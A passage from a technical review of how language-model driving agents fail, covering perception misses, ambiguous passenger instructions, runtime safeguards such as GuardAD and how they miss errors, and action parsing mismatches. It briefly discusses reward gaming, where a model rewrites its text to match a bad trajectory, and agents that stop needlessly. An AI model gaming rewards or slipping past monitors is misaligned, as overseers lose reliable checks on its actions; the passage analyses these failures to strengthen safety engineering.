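A model may detect an object without mentioning it. Both Alpamayo models mentioned a stopped car in the next lane less often as they approached it, which Nguyen and colleagues interpret as a sign that the car was no longer relevant. This explanation is less convincing when the models fail to mention a pedestrian in their own lane, who is always relevant. The Alpamayo results may also be worse than they would be on real roads, because the models were trained on real driving rather than CARLA. This mismatch does not apply to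 ORION, which was trained on CARLA data.

A model can mention an object but get its state wrong. When ORION mentioned a red light less than 10 metres away, it named the right colour only 54% of the time and otherwise usually called it green. A predicate based on reasoning that calls the light green would switch off the red-light rule just before the junction.

Nguyen and colleagues also found needless stops on an empty suburban road, where Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials while its reasoning described obstacles such as speed bumps and animals. When they replaced the reasoning with an instruction to accelerate, the model finished the route every time. The opposite error was worse, because it led to collisions. With a real pedestrian near the kerb, the car stopped in every trial when it used its own reasoning, but hit the pedestrian in all four trials when the reasoning was replaced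 with a statement that the road was clear. The false statement had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car, which is much easier to see.

Models that do not drive show a similar pattern on real images. In *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) asked three models to list the road users and traffic lights in 1,000 daytime front-camera images from nuScenes. Two people also labelled the images by hand.

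| Model | Objects overlooked | Objects invented | Images with a fully correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 2,862 | 1,418 | 7.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2,123 | 154 | 22.9% |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 1,591 | 252 | 28.7% |

GPT-4o missed about 14 objects for every one it invented. The prompt may have contributed, because it instructed the models to leave out anything not clearly visible. The models are also old now, and a car doesn't need to detect every vehicle in a distant queue. Still, missing objects is worse than inventing them for a safeguard whose rules apply only to objects it has found.

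Glare, fog and blur make these errors more common, but affect some models more than others. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) added such effects to driving images and tested five models. On 1,117 questions about objects, counts and directions, simulated glare reduced the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42.1% to 29.5% and that of Alpamayo 1.5 from 50.0% to 45.1%. Fog reduced their accuracy by only 1.5 and 2.6 percentage points, respectively. Accuracy hardly changed on questions from French driving theory tests, where general driving knowledge helps.

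Qwen's confidence did not fall when glare reduced its accuracy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 49.5 percentage points on clear images to 63.4 with glare. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 92% on clear images and 93% with glare. A safeguard that relied on this confidence would not detect the drop in accuracy.

Average perception scores can also hide the errors that matter to a cyclist. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, tested software that assigns every pixel of a street image to a class. They scored each class by dividing the overlap between its predicted and true areas by the total area covered by either. Severe motion blur lowered one system's average score from 77% to 43%. If the results are in the dataset's usual class order, the score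 fell from 98% to 84% for roads and from 51% to 4% for riders.

### Independent sensors

Better perception is the most direct remedy, but more than half of the remaining failures in the *AutoAgent0* study persisted even with perfect scene data. A method that improves one model's accuracy can also reduce another's. Mammen and colleagues tested a method that strengthens the parts of an image a model attends to. On the same questions about objects, counts and directions, it raised Alpamayo 1.5's accuracy by 8.0 percentage points on clear images and 3.2 under glare, but lowered LLaVA-OneVision's by 4.0 and 2.4 points.

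A second sensor helps most if it fails for different reasons than the first. Radar measures closing speed directly and works in glare and darkness, although a bicycle reflects less of its signal than a car does. Laser scanners measure distance directly. Two cameras side by side would be cheaper, but sun glare could blind both at once.

Suppose the camera software misses 5% of cyclists, radar misses 10%, and the misses are independent. Both sensors will miss 0.5% of cyclists. Exactly one will detect another 14%, so the safeguard needs a rule for disagreements. Accepting a detection from either sensor would keep the misses at 0.5% but let through false alarms from both. Requiring both to detect the cyclist would remove many false alarms, but the car would then miss 14.5% of cyclists, nearly three times as many as with the camera alone.

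Even very different sensors can fail together. If a parked van stands between the car and a cyclist, the camera, radar and laser scanner will probably all miss the cyclist, so a check for disagreement between them would not detect the error.

### "Unknown" as a third answer

Much of the danger comes from forcing uncertain evidence into "true" or "false". When the detector finds no cyclist behind a van, the honest answer is that it doesn't know whether there is one. Three-valued logic has a truth value for this. For the rule "if a cyclist is approaching in front, decelerate or stop", it gives the following results:

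| A cyclist is approaching | Proposed action: hold speed | Proposed action: decelerate |
|---|---|---|
| True | Breaks the rule | Satisfies the rule |
| False | Satisfies the rule | Satisfies the rule |
| Unknown | Unknown | Satisfies the rule |

A cautious safeguard accepts only actions that definitely satisfy the rule. So it would reject "hold speed" in the last row and accept "decelerate", which satisfies the rule whether or not the cyclist exists.

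When the software can't determine whether a predicate is true, the cautious assumption depends on the predicate. The safeguard should assume that a cyclist is approaching unless the software can rule it out, and that the light is not green unless the software can confirm that it is. Treating every unknown predicate as true would protect the cyclist but could let the car run a red light.

The software needs clear criteria for assigning the value "unknown". For example, it could do so when a detection score lies between 0.2 and 0.6, when two sensors disagree, or when something blocks the view of the relevant region. If these criteria are too broad, the car will slow down constantly. Easing off the accelerator until the next images arrive is often a better response to an "unknown" than a full stop.

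*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) suggests that language models could help monitors with incomplete information by predicting what is likely to happen next. When a prediction is unreliable, the system would fall back to conventional monitoring. This fallback is important because if a language model replaces "unknown" with a confident guess that the road is clear, the safeguard again relies on a predicate that may be false.

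### Thresholds with a guarantee

Engineers often choose thresholds such as 0.50 by trial and error. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that chooses them from data, with a guarantee on the error rate. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey by Lindemann, Zhao and Yu (2024), covers its use in controllers, in checks made before a system runs, and in monitors that operate while it runs.

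*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) applies the method to predicates. A neural network turns each camera image into an embedding (a list of numbers), and the predicate counts as true if a distance calculated from the embedding is at most a threshold ε. A larger ε therefore catches more real cases but causes more false alarms.

To choose ε, engineers collect n recorded drives in which the predicate was true at some point. From each drive they take the largest distance among the frames where it was true. This is the most difficult frame in the drive, and any smaller threshold would miss it. They then put the n values in order and set ε to the k-th smallest, where

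k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and α is the error rate they are willing to accept. For a new drive, the guarantee is

P(the threshold catches every frame where the predicate is true) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 recorded drives and α = 5%, k is 95. If the new drive comes from the same conditions as the old ones, its largest distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. In 95 of those places it is no larger than ε, so the threshold has a 95% chance of catching every relevant frame in the new drive.

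Counting whole drives is a major advantage because frames from one drive are not independent. If the detector misses a cyclist in 40 consecutive frames, that counts as one failed drive rather than 40 pieces of evidence. Requiring detection in every frame is stricter than necessary for a safeguard that needs only one detection before it is too late to brake. Engineers could instead take the smallest distance before the braking point in each drive, which would allow a lower threshold and cause fewer false alarms.

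The guarantee requires the new drive to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that the order in which the drives occurred carries no information about them. If engineers collect their data in summer and the car then drives into low winter sun, this assumption fails and the true miss rate can be far above α. The safeguard can also break the assumption by making the car brake earlier than it did in the recorded drives, which changes the images the camera records.

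Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average across all drives. Suppose 10% of drives involve glare, and the threshold catches every relevant frame in only 60% of those drives but in 98.9% of the others. The overall success rate is still 95%. Separate thresholds for glare and clear weather would solve this, but each needs its own data. For α = 0.1%, the method needs at least 999 recorded drives per condition to produce a useful threshold.

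The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. A threshold so high that the predicate is always true would never miss a cyclist, but the car couldn't make progress. Conformal prediction can choose a good threshold if the score is informative, but it can't improve the score itself.

### Detecting that perception has failed

Another approach is to monitor the perception software and mark its predicates as unknown when it seems to be failing. The model's own uncertainty would be the most convenient signal, but it can be unreliable. Mammen and colleagues measured how well an uncertainty score separated right from wrong answers, on a scale where 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect. On the questions about objects, counts and directions, LLaVA-OneVision scored 64.7% with clear images but only 52.1% with glare, when the signal would have been most useful. Alpamayo 1.5 scored just 51.7%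 even with clear images.

Asking the model several times doesn't solve the problem either. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues had LLaVA describe each image five times and used GPT-4o to check whether the first answer agreed with the other four. In the first of two runs, the check rejected 305 of 310 wrong answers, but also 633 of 690 right ones. What counted as right is unclear, since LLaVA's list of objects was fully correct for only 78 of the 1,000 images. On any definition, a monitor that rejects more than 90% of right answers would stop the car almost constantly. It would also miss any mistake that the model repeats in all five answers. The models took about six seconds to respond on average, and a car at 50 km/h travels 83 metres in that time.

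Simple physical checks are probably more useful. A cyclist who was 30 metres ahead a tenth of a second ago can't have left the road. If the detection disappears, a monitor can estimate the cyclist's current position from the last known position and speed, and mark the predicate as unknown until the camera finds the cyclist again. Other checks can look for a very bright or blurred image, or for a patch that stays the same while the rest of the scene moves, which suggests dirt on the lens. These checks need little computation, but the first can't help with a cyclist whom the software has never detected.

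Engineers can test such monitors with the method that Nascimento and colleagues used for perception errors. They would delete the cyclist from the perception output in a simulator, sometimes for one frame and sometimes for the whole encounter, and record whether the monitor reacted in time for the car to stop. They would also run the same routes without deletions to measure how often the monitor slows the car unnecessarily.

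## Instruction ambiguity

An agent can detect every lane, car and cyclist correctly and still not know where its passenger wants to go. Four kinds of instruction cause trouble:

- A route command can fit two branches. Where a road splits to the left and right, "go straight" describes both roads about equally well.
- A reference can fit two objects. "Stop behind that car" isn't enough if there are two parked cars ahead.
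- A request can leave its limits unstated. "Hurry" could mean taking a quicker route, accelerating harder or breaking the speed limit.
- An instruction can conflict with the scene or the law, for example "change lanes now" while a lorry is alongside. The meaning is clear, so asking the passenger to explain it wouldn't help.

Passengers often rely on their surroundings to make their directions clear. *Instructions Before Actions* (Martinez-Sanchez and Greer, 2026) compares one passenger's directions with those of Google Maps for the same 87 manoeuvres. The passenger used words such as "here" or "now" for 43.7% of the manoeuvres and never gave a distance. The passenger named the road for 1.1%, compared with 93.1% for Google Maps. Other passengers may speak differently, but an agent that takes spoken directions has to expect instructions such as "turn here".

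### Driving into the fork

Li and colleagues published an example of the first kind from DriveVLA-W0. The model approaches a Y-shaped junction with the command "go straight" and plans a path into the area between the two branches. The scene comes from a recorded drive, so no car left the road. Li and colleagues show one case and don't report how often this happens.

They blame NAVSIM's commands, which only distinguish left, straight and right. This explains why the model couldn't know which branch to take, but not why it took neither. A human driver given the same command would also have to guess, but would normally take one of the branches.

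The training objective may be part of the reason. One version of DriveVLA-W0 learns by minimising the absolute distance between its waypoints and those of the recorded driver. Suppose half the drivers in similar scenes went left and half went right, and the two roads are six metres apart at some waypoint. If the model places that waypoint x metres from the left road, its average error is

½·x + ½·(6 − x) = 3 metres

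for any x from 0 to 6. The middle of the fork is no worse than either road, so training gives the model no reason to commit. With squared error, the average would be 9 in the middle and 18 on either road, and training would actively favour the middle. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. Versions that predict trajectories as tokens can represent the two roads as separate options, but they may still choose a different one at each step.

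GuardAD would probably miss both problems. None of the predicates Zhang and colleagues defined covers the passenger's intended route. If the junction is empty and has no signals, no constraint is active and "go straight" passes. If the agent chooses left and then right at the next decision, both choices can pass because each branch is safe on its own. The danger comes from switching late, when a car at 50 km/h may be 25 metres closer to the fork.

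A check against a map would reject a path that crosses a traffic island, but might accept a similar path if only paint separates the roads. A better check would require the planned path to stay within one branch, and would reject a switch to the other branch once the car is close to the fork. This check wouldn't depend on which branch the passenger meant.

### Changing only the instruction

In *ICR-Drive*, Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026) tested how much the wording of instructions affects driving. They ran two language-model agents, LMDrive and BEVDriver, on the same CARLA routes with the same weather, traffic and random seed, and rewrote the instructions in four ways. For example, they changed "Proceed ahead and make a left turn" to a paraphrase ("Just up ahead, take a left"), a vague instruction ("Make a turn up ahead"), a version with typing errors, or a contradictory instruction ("Ignore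 the navigation and turn right"). The table shows the change in driving score, which has a maximum of 100.

| Instruction | LMDrive, short routes | LMDrive, full routes | BEVDriver, short routes | BEVDriver, full routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (score) | 70.4 | 35.6 | 70.2 | 48.9 |
| Paraphrase | −14.9 | +5.1 | −9.0 | −5.6 |
| Vague | −15.2 | −7.1 | −9.8 | −17.7 |
| Typing errors | −14.4 | +9.4 | −0.5 | −6.1 |
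| Contradictory | −33.6 | −4.4 | −32.5 | −14.3 |

Vague and contradictory instructions lowered the score in every column. The smaller changes are hard to interpret because typing errors raised LMDrive's score by 9.4 points on the full routes. Either the agent reacts to wording in ways that have little to do with meaning, as Hamid and colleagues suggest, or the score can vary this much by chance.

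The vague instructions are also a harsh test, because nobody can tell from "make a turn" that the planned route goes left, and even a perfect driver would sometimes take the wrong road. How the agents failed matters more for safety. With vague instructions, runs mostly ended because the car left the planned route, and seldom because it got stuck. The agents generally picked a road without showing doubt.

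Counting violations can hide failures caused by ambiguous instructions. When instructions were vague, BEVDriver's average route completion on the full routes fell from 59.7% to 32.0%, while its infraction score improved from 0.82 to 0.95. It committed fewer violations largely because it drove less of the route.

Even a clear instruction may have little effect on how a model drives. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) ran driving models twice from the same starting point, each time with a different feasible instruction, such as "turn left" or "go straight". An agent that always turns left passes half of these runs without following instructions. Across six models in CARLA, 93.2% of successful runs were paired with a failed one, and the best models completed both instructions in only 1.04% of pairs. In scenes reconstructed from real roads, Alpamayo 1.5 never crashed or left the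 road, but it never completed both instructions in a pair.

### Instructions that conflict with the scene

In *SafeDriveVLA*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents dangerous instructions at critical moments on 150 CARLA routes, such as to stay in lane and hold a speed when an obstacle blocked the lane. SimLingo accepts a tag that prioritizes either instructions or safety. The SafeDriveVLA model first selects whether to carry out the instruction at once (strict), follow it while giving way to hazards (cautious) or override it (fallback). A second network helps by predicting what would happen if the car obeyed.

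| Agent | Collisions | Traffic violations | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, default | 66 | 60 | 36.7% |
| SimLingo, instructions first | 166 | 57 | 12.7% |
| SimLingo, safety first | 60 | 61 | 38.0% |
| SafeDriveVLA without modes or predictions | 46 | 47 | 45.3% |
| SafeDriveVLA | 38 | 9 | 67.3% |

The priority given to instructions clearly matters, since SimLingo had 100 more collisions when it put instructions first than in its default setting. Adding a tag that asked for safety had little effect. SafeDriveVLA had 38 collisions, compared with SimLingo's 60. Most of that improvement came from the different underlying model, since the new components only reduced collisions from 46 to 38. Those components had a much larger effect on traffic violations.

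A car that ignores its passenger would also do well on this test, so Xie and colleagues ran a second one with no traffic and only green lights, where the car should follow every instruction. SimLingo completed none of the lane changes it was given in words, although it had managed 83% in an open-loop test. SafeDriveVLA followed 83.0% of all the manoeuvre instructions. With the modes but not the predictions, it followed only 59.8%, because it was too cautious when it could not determine that an instruction was harmless.

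DriveVLA-W0 also performed worse with conflicting commands. When Xie and colleagues replaced the correct command with a turn that would cause a collision or take the car off the road, the model's NAVSIM score fell by 10.1 points, mainly because the car made less progress. The test was open-loop, so it doesn't show whether the car would have recovered.

### Naming the branch

The Y-junction problem is partly avoidable, because the route planner has usually already chosen a road. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer compared Apple Maps, Google Maps and Waze on 170 manoeuvres, and each app named the road more than 90% of the time. A command set with only left, straight and right discards that information. The planner could instead identify the branch or lane, or send a waypoint on the correct road.

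Software can also look for ambiguous junctions before the trip, for example by counting the exits within 30 degrees of straight ahead. If there are two, the command "go straight" is unsafe, and the planner should replace it with "keep left" or "keep right".

The format makes little difference on ordinary routes. SimLingo succeeded on 65.8% of Bench2Drive routes with commands and 67.3% with waypoints, but these averages don't measure performance at forks separately. For spoken directions, a separate component could match the passenger's words to a branch on the map and pass only the branch to the agent. Tests by Martinez-Sanchez and Greer at real intersections give this some support. In those tests, Qwen-Drive followed alternative manoeuvres more reliably when given a fixed command than when given a sentence.

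### A fixed order of priority

To handle unstated limits and conflicts, the agent could first discard every manoeuvre that risks a collision, then every illegal one, and then use the passenger's wishes to choose among the rest. If no legal manoeuvre is safe, it could break a minor rule, for example by crossing a solid line to avoid a pedestrian.

With this order, "hurry" can change the route or how quickly the car accelerates, but not the speed limit. The passenger loses little time, because a five-kilometre trip takes six minutes at 50 km/h and five at 60. The braking distance is 44% longer at 60.

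Older modular systems enforced such a priority order with a rule-based planner, but SafeDriveVLA has to learn it from examples. In 600 test frames, its choice of mode matched rule-derived labels 90.2% of the time, but only 77% for left turns, so a fixed rule should still override the model when they disagree. However, a priority order can't determine which branch to take at the Y-junction, because both are safe and legal.

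### Knowing when to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots in household-type tasks. For example, when a robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls, a language model lists possible next steps and gives each a confidence score. Conformal prediction sets a cut-off from past examples with known answers, and the robot keeps every option above it. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

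Suppose the car reaches a fork, the cut-off is 0.25, and the model gives the left branch 0.48, the right branch 0.44 and stopping 0.05. Two options score above the cut-off, so the car should ask the passenger which to take. If the passenger had said "towards the station" and the left branch scored 0.93, the car could go left without asking.

KnowNo can guarantee a chosen average success rate if new situations resemble the examples and people answer correctly. Ren and colleagues report that it needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with. A car's passenger may be asleep or may not know the road, and a car in traffic cannot wait for an answer nearly as easily as a robot holding a bowl can.

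The spread of a driving model's own plans can be a misleading measure of its certainty. In an open-loop test by You and colleagues, the reference paths for two different instructions were 3.96 metres apart on average, but the paths that four models predicted were only 0.18 to 0.36 metres apart. A model that barely responds to instructions may therefore look certain at a fork because its plans are very similar. It would be safer to take the possible branches from a map and have a separate model judge which ones fit the instruction.

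The driving studies from 2026 mostly test whether agents follow, ignore or override instructions. They don't give an agent credit for asking a sensible question, so they can't show whether KnowNo would work on the road.

Asking for clarification also helps only if the agent follows the answer. *NavBind* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether indoor navigation models follow instructions at 3,252 forks. In 80.4% of cases, StreamVLN became more likely to take each branch when the instruction described that branch. Uni-NaVid did so in 29.2%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. The models responded more strongly to the instruction when the choice was between opposite turns than when it was between going forward and turning. If driving agents behave similarly, "Left or right?" would be a better question than "Straight on or left?"

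### Is there time for an answer?

The car should ask only if it can reach the right lane before the fork after hearing the answer. Suppose it needs 1.8 seconds to notice the ambiguity, 2 to ask, 3 for the passenger to reply, another 1.8 to make a new decision and 4 to move into position:

1.8 + 2 + 3 + 1.8 + 4 = 12.6 seconds

The two decision times match those of DriveLM with GuardAD, and the other values are assumptions. At 50 km/h the car travels 175 metres in this time. It can gain a few seconds by slowing down early, and the table is based on gentle braking at 1.5 m/s² to 20 km/h.

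| Distance to the fork | Time at 50 km/h | Time if the car slows down | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 14.4 s | 31.8 s | Ask |
| 100 m | 7.2 s | 13.8 s | Slow down and ask, if traffic behind allows |
| 40 m | 2.9 s | 3.6 s | Choose a branch without asking |

In the study by Martinez-Sanchez and Greer, the passenger gave the first instruction a median of 22.8 seconds before the end of the manoeuvre. If the turn takes five seconds, that leaves about 18 seconds, which is enough for the agent to ask one question. The navigation apps' median first prompt came between 25 and 42 seconds before the manoeuvre. But these are medians, and a passenger who says "turn here" at the last moment leaves no time for a question.

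When there is no time to clarify an instruction at a fork, the car should take the branch on its planned route. If it has no route, it should follow the branch its current lane leads into, as long as that road is clear. It should then keep to that choice. If the passenger says "no, left!" after the last point where the car can safely switch, it should treat this as a request for a new route. Taking the wrong road usually adds a few minutes to the trip, while a late swerve can cause a crash. The car should stop at the fork only if neither branch is safe, because drivers behind may not expect it to stop.

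The other kinds of instruction need different defaults. If "stop behind that car" could mean either of two cars, the agent can stop behind the nearer one if that is safe and legal, because it can still drive on to the other. "Hurry" has no deadline, so the agent can drive normally while it asks what the passenger wants. If the passenger asks for a lane change with a lorry alongside, the agent should stay in its lane, explain why, and change lanes once there is room.

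## Action parsing mismatches

Software has to turn a driving agent's answer into steering, throttle and brake. An action parsing mismatch occurs when the safeguard checks, or the car carries out, an action other than the one in the answer. This can happen even if the agent interprets its passenger correctly and chooses a safe manoeuvre. The GuardAD study counted these mismatches in its "others" class, so their frequency is unknown. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GuardAD depends on reading the agent's action correctly, and they plan to improve this step.

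### From the answer to the controls

Bench2ADVLM uses a second language model to translate the agent's answer into controls. Zhang and colleagues write its job as

u = F(text, images, P, U)

- u is the control command. It consists of steering from −1 to 1, throttle from 0 to 1 and brake from 0 to 1.
- F is the second language model, which acts as a translator.
- P is a fixed prompt for the translation.
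- U is a list of control commands to choose from. It is empty if the translator writes its own numbers.

The translator also receives the camera images, or a written description of them if it can't process images, so it can overrule the agent. If the agent writes "keep going" but the translator detects a pedestrian, the translator may brake, and the agent gets the credit. The translator can just as easily spoil a good decision. The same Dolphins agent succeeded on 6 to 22 of the 220 standard routes (2.73% to 10.00%), depending only on the translator and whether it had a list.

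### Output that software cannot read

The parser, the software that reads a model's answer, requires a particular format, such as a single letter. A model could break that format by adding text around the letter, writing too much or leaving out a required tag. Asking the same question again may not help at a temperature of 0, because the model then always chooses its most probable token and would normally give the same unreadable answer.

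In *AutoAgent0*, three recent models (Qwen3.5-9B, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5) each responded to the same 20 saved situations in which a car needed a recovery manoeuvre. All 60 replies were readable JSON, a structured text format. The test was small, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5% overall, or 14% for any one model. The system made 60 recovery requests on 12 routes in the study's latency test, so a 5% failure rate would mean about one unreadable reply every four routes.

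A reply that parses correctly can still be wrong. In one simulator run, Qwen chose to creep forward, swerve left, then creep forward again. Each action was valid, but Qwen had misjudged how the vehicle blocking its path was moving, which side to pass it on and where its own car could drive. The run ended in a collision and a timeout after 72.9% of the route.

### Two readings of one sentence

A misread answer is harder to notice than an unreadable one because the software reports no error. For example, a parser that stores only one manoeuvre might record "slow down, then turn" as "turn". A keyword parser would also find "turn" in "do not turn until the cyclist has passed". Numbers can also be misread. If the agent outputs "50" for 50 km/h and the controller reads it as metres per second, the speed becomes 180 km/h.

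A parsing mismatch is especially dangerous if the checker and the controller read the answer separately. GuardAD's simulator test was probably set up this way, with the safeguard extracting predicates from DriveLM's answer and a LLaMA model translating the same answer into controls. In SafeAuto, the rule checker examines the agent's verbal description of the manoeuvre, and the agent normally gives its speed and course in a later answer.

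In a hypothetical example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h, and a cyclist 25 metres ahead is riding at 18 km/h. The junction is well beyond the cyclist.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Agent | Writes "Slow down for the cyclist, then turn right" |
| Checker's parser | Sets the predicates "decelerate" and "turn right" to true |
| Checker | Finds that "decelerate" satisfies the cyclist rule and accepts the action |
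| Controller's parser | Stores one manoeuvre, "turn right", and leaves the target speed at 50 km/h |
| Controller | Holds 50 km/h until the turn |

The car reaches the cyclist after 2.8 seconds. The agent's decision and the rule check were both correct. If the car's log contains only the sentence and the verdict, investigators will see no sign that the second parser was at fault.

The simplest fix is to parse the model's answer once and give the same structured action to both the checker and the controller. That action needs to keep the steps in order and include its units. *AutoAgent0* includes the unit in the name of its speed field, "target_speed_mps", where "mps" means metres per second.

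### "Decelerate" without a rate

A parser can read "decelerate" correctly and still not know how hard to brake. In the same situation, three braking rates have very different results:

| Deceleration | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | The car hits the cyclist after 3.5 seconds, while travelling 19 km/h faster than the bicycle |
| 2 m/s² | The gap shrinks to about 5 metres |
| 4 m/s² | The gap shrinks to about 15 metres |

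All three satisfy the rule "decelerate or stop". If the agent doesn't give a rate or a target speed, the translator has to supply one. This may be why DriveLM completed more routes in Bench2ADVLM when it could add a speed to its text.

A more useful action would be "slow to 18 km/h within 20 metres". The checker can calculate that this requires a deceleration of about 4.2 m/s², and the controller has a target speed and distance.

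### When the words and the trajectory disagree

Some vision-language-action models write out their reasoning and then produce a trajectory. Training on recorded drives can teach a model to do both well without teaching it to make the trajectory match the reasoning. If the images are usually enough to predict the trajectory, the model may learn to predict it without using the text.

The text's influence also varies by scene. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, a false statement that the road was clear led Alpamayo 1.5 to hit a pedestrian but not a stopped car. A safeguard that checks only the text therefore can't predict whether the car will act on it.

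Researchers can measure agreement by converting each trajectory into a label, such as "keep speed" or "slow down", and comparing it with the label in the text. The percentage can be misleading, though, because most driving is uneventful. If the text and the trajectory each say "keep speed" 80% of the time, they will agree in 68% of scenes even if they have nothing to do with each other:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

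An agreement rate of 75% would then be only slightly better than chance. Reporting agreement separately for scenes in which the text includes "slow down" or "stop" would be more informative.

Wei and colleagues have GPT-5.2 rate how well a model's final decision follows from the evidence the model has written down. Both the evidence and the decision are text, so a model could get a perfect score and still produce a trajectory that contradicts its decision.

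Agreement doesn't make an action safe either. When Alpamayo 1.5 drove into the pedestrian, its trajectory matched the false statement perfectly.

### Restricting what the agent can say

Restricting the agent to a fixed list of actions is one way to prevent unreadable output. AutoAgent0 has 15 recovery manoeuvres, each with an identifier, and the prompt lists the ones available at that moment. The software checks that the identifier in the reply is on the list. This check catches an invented manoeuvre, but not a wrong choice from the list, such as "lane_left" when the free lane is on the right.

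Constrained decoding enforces a format while the model is writing. At each step, the software assigns zero probability to every token that would break the format and rescales the other probabilities, so the model can't produce an improperly formatted answer.

However, this can hide a warning. Suppose the allowed answers are "keep", "slow" and "stop", and glare has blinded the camera. The model gives a 90% probability to starting a sentence such as "I cannot see the road", 4% to "keep", and 3% each to "slow" and "stop". After rescaling, "keep" has a probability of 40%, so the software selects it. The output is valid, but the car keeps driving without seeing the road. The list should therefore include an answer such as "unsure", and the software should raise an alarm when the answers it removes held most of the probability.

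Evidence on fixed lists of control commands is mixed. In Bench2ADVLM, Zhang and colleagues tested four agents with two translators, each with and without such a list. With LLaMA-3-8B as the translator, the list raised the success rate of all four agents by 0.9 to 2.3 percentage points. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, it lowered the success rate of three agents and cut Dolphins' successful routes from 18 to 6. Driving was smoother with the list in all eight comparisons and slower in seven. A list probably helps only if it contains suitable commands and the translator chooses well among them.

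GuardAD's results are more encouraging. In one variant, Zhang and colleagues removed every action that violated a constraint and took the agent's highest-scoring remaining action, without prompting the agent again. DriveLM's judged accident rate was 40.26% with this variant and 35.61% with standard GuardAD. The variant achieved 84% of standard GuardAD's improvement when GPT-4o was the judge and 72% when Qwen-3 was.

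### Numbers written as text

An agent can also name the right manoeuvre but give the wrong number. Models are usually trained to write numbers using cross-entropy, a loss that depends only on the probability of the correct token. Suppose the true speed is 12.46 and the model gives the correct second digit, 2, a probability of 60%. The loss for that digit is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, whether the other 40% goes to 3 or to 9. Training therefore penalises probability placed on 19 no more than probability placed on 13, although 19 is much further from the true speed.

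A separate output layer could predict the number directly, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the model would then lose its ability to answer in words. For SafeAuto, they changed the loss instead. Their position-dependent cross-entropy (PDCE) is

PDCE loss = Σ_i w_i · KL(P_i ‖ D(μ_i, σ))

- i runs over the digits of the number, and μ_i is the correct digit at position i.
- P_i is the model's probability distribution over the possible digits at that position.
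- D is the target distribution, a bell curve centred on the correct digit, with a width set by σ.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far P_i is from the target and is zero if they are identical.
- w_i is a weight that gets smaller for later digits, because an error in the tens matters more than one in the hundredths.

Zhang and colleagues report results for σ = 0.35. If the bell curve is scaled to sum to 1 over the ten digits, the target for the second digit puts about 97% on 2 and 1.6% each on 1 and 3. A model that puts 60% on 2 and 40% on 3 has a divergence of 1.0. If the 40% goes to 4 instead, the divergence is 5.9, so the loss now penalises larger errors more.

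The weights come from the same bell curves. In 12.46, the weight of the 2 is the target probability of the 1, and the weight of the 4 is the product of the target probabilities of the 1 and the 2. The printed formula also multiplies by the target probability of the current digit, which makes little difference here. With σ = 0.35, the four weights are 1, 0.97, 0.94 and 0.90, so similar that most of the benefit probably comes from the bell-shaped targets. With σ = 1, the third weight would be only 0.17.

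Every number also has to have the same length, so 8.1 becomes "08.100" and the first digit always stands for tens.

On BDD-X, SafeAuto's typical error was 5.8% lower for speed and 14.1% lower for course than that of the best earlier systems. The full SafeAuto system also retrieves similar past drives, so these gains can't be attributed to the loss alone.

The loss still scores each digit separately. If the true speed is 12.99, it penalises leaning towards 13 as much as leaning towards 11, although 13.00 would be almost right. It also trains the model to match the recorded driver's speed, not its own sentence, so the model could still write "slow down" and then output its current speed.

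### Training words and actions to agree

Training can address this disagreement. Hu and colleagues describe action dreaming, a method in SimLingo that aligns verbal instructions with sequences of controls. They take SimLingo's high score on Bench2Drive as a sign that language can influence driving decisions, but the score doesn't isolate the effect of action dreaming. In the closed-loop test by Xie and colleagues, SimLingo completed none of the lane changes it was given in words, so the alignment was incomplete.

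Reinforcement learning could add a reward whenever the trajectory's label matches the label in the text. This reward should count for less than safety, because a model can earn it by changing its text to fit a bad trajectory. A model can also earn it with vague text such as "adjust speed as needed", which fits almost any trajectory.

Format rewards have a similar weakness. Wei and colleagues trained a model to draw boxes around the objects it reasons about. The model receives one point if every box has its tags and lists its coordinates in the right order, and none otherwise. A correctly written box around the wrong object would still earn the point, so the training has separate rewards for the box's position and the description of its contents.

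### Checking the trajectory

The most reliable remedy is probably to check the trajectory itself. In the cyclist example, suppose the trajectory is a list of the car's positions at half-second intervals. If consecutive positions are always 6.9 metres apart, a checker can calculate, without reading the agent's sentence, that the car will keep travelling at 50 km/h. It can also predict the collision, as long as the perception software has detected the cyclist.

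The car may be unable to follow the planned trajectory, so the check needs to account for the car's physical limits. *AutoAgent0* fills in positions every 0.1 seconds and then limits the planned motion to an acceleration of 3.5 m/s² and a braking rate of 4.0 m/s². If the plan has a car at 50 km/h stop within 10 metres, the check will therefore use a stopping distance of about 24 metres.

The controller can still fail to keep the car on the planned trajectory on a wet road or in a sharp bend. A second check should compare the car's measured speed and position with the plan and intervene if the difference is too large.

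The sentence is still useful as a warning. If the text is "slow down" but the planned speed is constant, something has gone wrong, even if the trajectory is safe. In that case, the car could follow the trajectory and record the mismatch for engineers to investigate.

### A safe response to unreadable output

Some output will still be unreadable, so engineers need to decide in advance what the car will do then. The worst choice is to fill in missing values silently. For example, if the brake value is missing and the parser replaces it with 0, the car doesn't brake.

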